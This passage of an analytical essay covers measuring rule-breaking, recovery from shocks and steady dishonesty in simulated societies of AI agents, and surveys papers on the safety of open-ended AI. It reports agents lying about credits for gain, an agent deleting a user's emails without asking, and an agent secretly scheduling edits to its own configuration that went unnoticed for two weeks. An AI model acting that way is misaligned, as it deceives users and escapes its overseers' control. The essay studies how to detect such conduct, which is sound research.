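For a whole society, the useful distance is how much further misconduct could increase before it sustained itself. In the earlier toy model of conformity, where one agent in ten always keeps the rule, that tipping point comes when two thirds of agents break the rule. A society with 40 percent rule-breakers is 27 percentage points below the tipping point, and one with 60 percent is only 7 points below. Rule-breaking is falling in both, so an observer could not tell from the current trend which society is in danger.

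The tipping point of a real society isn't known in advance, but an experimenter can disturb the society and see how it recovers. Suppose agents normally break rules in 1 percent of actions. After a thief arrives, the rate jumps to 5 percent, then falls to 3, 2 and 1.5 percent over the next three days, so half of the excess remains each day. If 80 percent of the excess remained each day after a similar shock a week later, the society would have become less able to restore order, even if its conduct looked normal between the shocks. Runs without a thief would show how much the rate varies anyway. The rate would also recover if the offenders died, so the Price equation would be useful here too, to separate the effect of deaths from changes in the survivors' behavior.

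Akkil and colleagues say their platform can stage such shocks, including a rogue agent, a phishing attack or a sudden shortage. They do not test recovery this way in their comparison of the five worlds.

However, viability theory can't supply the standard of conduct. Masumori and colleagues write that a budget whose exhaustion means death "makes persistence normative" for their OpenLife agents, meaning that things are good or bad for an agent depending on whether they help it continue. By that standard, a lie that brings in credits is good. Researchers have to add honesty as a limit themselves, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether that limit should allow one lie in a thousand messages or none.

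### Are open-ended systems harder to keep safe?

Limits are hardest to set for behavior nobody has thought of. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a tension between creativity and control. In most machine learning, the designer specifies the result the system should achieve, but the designer of an open-ended system sets only the incentives and surroundings, much as a regulator does for an economy, and has less control over the outcome. For example, evolution favored survival and reproduction, but it produced people who use birth control.

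Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, develop this into a more formal argument. Because an open-ended system keeps producing novel artifacts, nobody can list all its possible failures in advance, and a safety test covers only behavior similar to what the testers have seen. The estimated risk may be acceptable for the next artifact but too high for a later one. Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety approval expires and evaluation has to continue for as long as the system runs.

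The conclusion is sensible, but novelty alone doesn't establish it. A system could keep producing surprising melodies without ever harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of open-endedness implies misalignment only with a further assumption about human values. One of their main examples also fits the argument poorly. An agent deleted a user's emails after its harness had dropped an instruction to ask first, but that memory failure could happen in a system that never invents anything. A better example is an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. According to the report they cite, people noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later.

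Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that open-ended systems may have regularities at a higher level, even if the details are unpredictable. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads damaged the ecosystem without affecting the pest. Breeders check every generation, which may be why they succeed more often than people who release an animal without checking on later generations.

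Another reply is that safety measures can evolve too. Hughes and colleagues argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that people should build systems whose safety adapts and strengthens as new risks arise. Their requirement that an open-ended system be learnable offers some support for this. But a monitor that learns from failures can adapt to each kind only after it has happened once, which is acceptable for spam but not for irreversible harm.

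Chen and colleagues think researchers should welcome unpredictability. That is reasonable for a simulation, where a surprise is a finding, but much less so for agents with access to a company's bank account. Chen and colleagues also call for research on long-range drift in norms, so they don't welcome every surprise.

Predicting behavior may be unnecessary if software can block harmful actions. Akkil and colleagues recommend checks that stop a forbidden action whatever the agent's reasons for it. For example, an agent can't burn down a library if the software blocks its arson tool. Lying is much harder to block, because agents use the same tools for lies as for honest messages. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to known safe behavior, but this may not prevent lying, because a lie can differ from the truth by a single word, as "I have no credits" does from "I have ten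 credits."

Biologists are also debating how urgent the problem is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their warning about AI systems that evolve outside human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that such systems would be dangerous but thinks the warning overstates how close we are to having them. Müller and colleagues reply that uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable precautions. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. The terms of the Price equation would be natural candidates, since they show whether some agents leave more successors than others and whether the successors resemble them. The simulated market would meet any reasonable threshold, but its designers deliberately built in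 copying, variation and selection.

Researchers could test the argument on an agent society by copying its complete state on day five and continuing it in ten separate runs, as Ecoffet and colleagues propose for open-ended systems in general. If the same few kinds of misconduct appeared in all ten, a list of likely failures would be useful even though nobody could predict the details. Researchers could then estimate how complete the list was with the Good–Turing method. If agents committed 200 violations, and six of these were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next violation would be of a new kind is about 6/200, or 3 percent. This estimate assumes that the society keeps behaving as it has so far. An open-ended society would not, so new kinds of violations would appear more often than the estimate predicted.

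### Steady dishonesty

A society can be dishonest without drifting. Suppose every agent lies about its credits in a tenth of its messages throughout the simulation. Both terms of the Price equation are zero. The lie has high evolutionary activity because agents keep using it, and after a shock the society quickly returns to its usual rate of lying. A steadily honest society would produce the same results.

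When conduct changes, the measures don't show whether it has become better or worse. Rule-breaking might rise because agents refuse to obey a cruel law, or fall because they have legalized theft. Agents in Project Sid similarly changed their rules when they lowered a tax, and then went on obeying the constitution. To avoid being misled by changes in the law, researchers should score actions against a fixed list of rules as well as the society's current ones.

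Novelty has the same problem, because a novelty score would not separate honest research from deceptive research. On day 12 in the mixed world, a Claude agent called Lovely published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions, with four predictions and their probabilities so that others could check them later. The Claude world's experiments with false claims were also new and elaborate.

To detect steady dishonesty, researchers need questions with known answers. A neighbor could ask each agent for its credit balance every day in ordinary conversation, and the researchers could compare the replies with the ledger. They would have to decide before the run how many false replies were too many, and include days when the agent had something to gain by lying.
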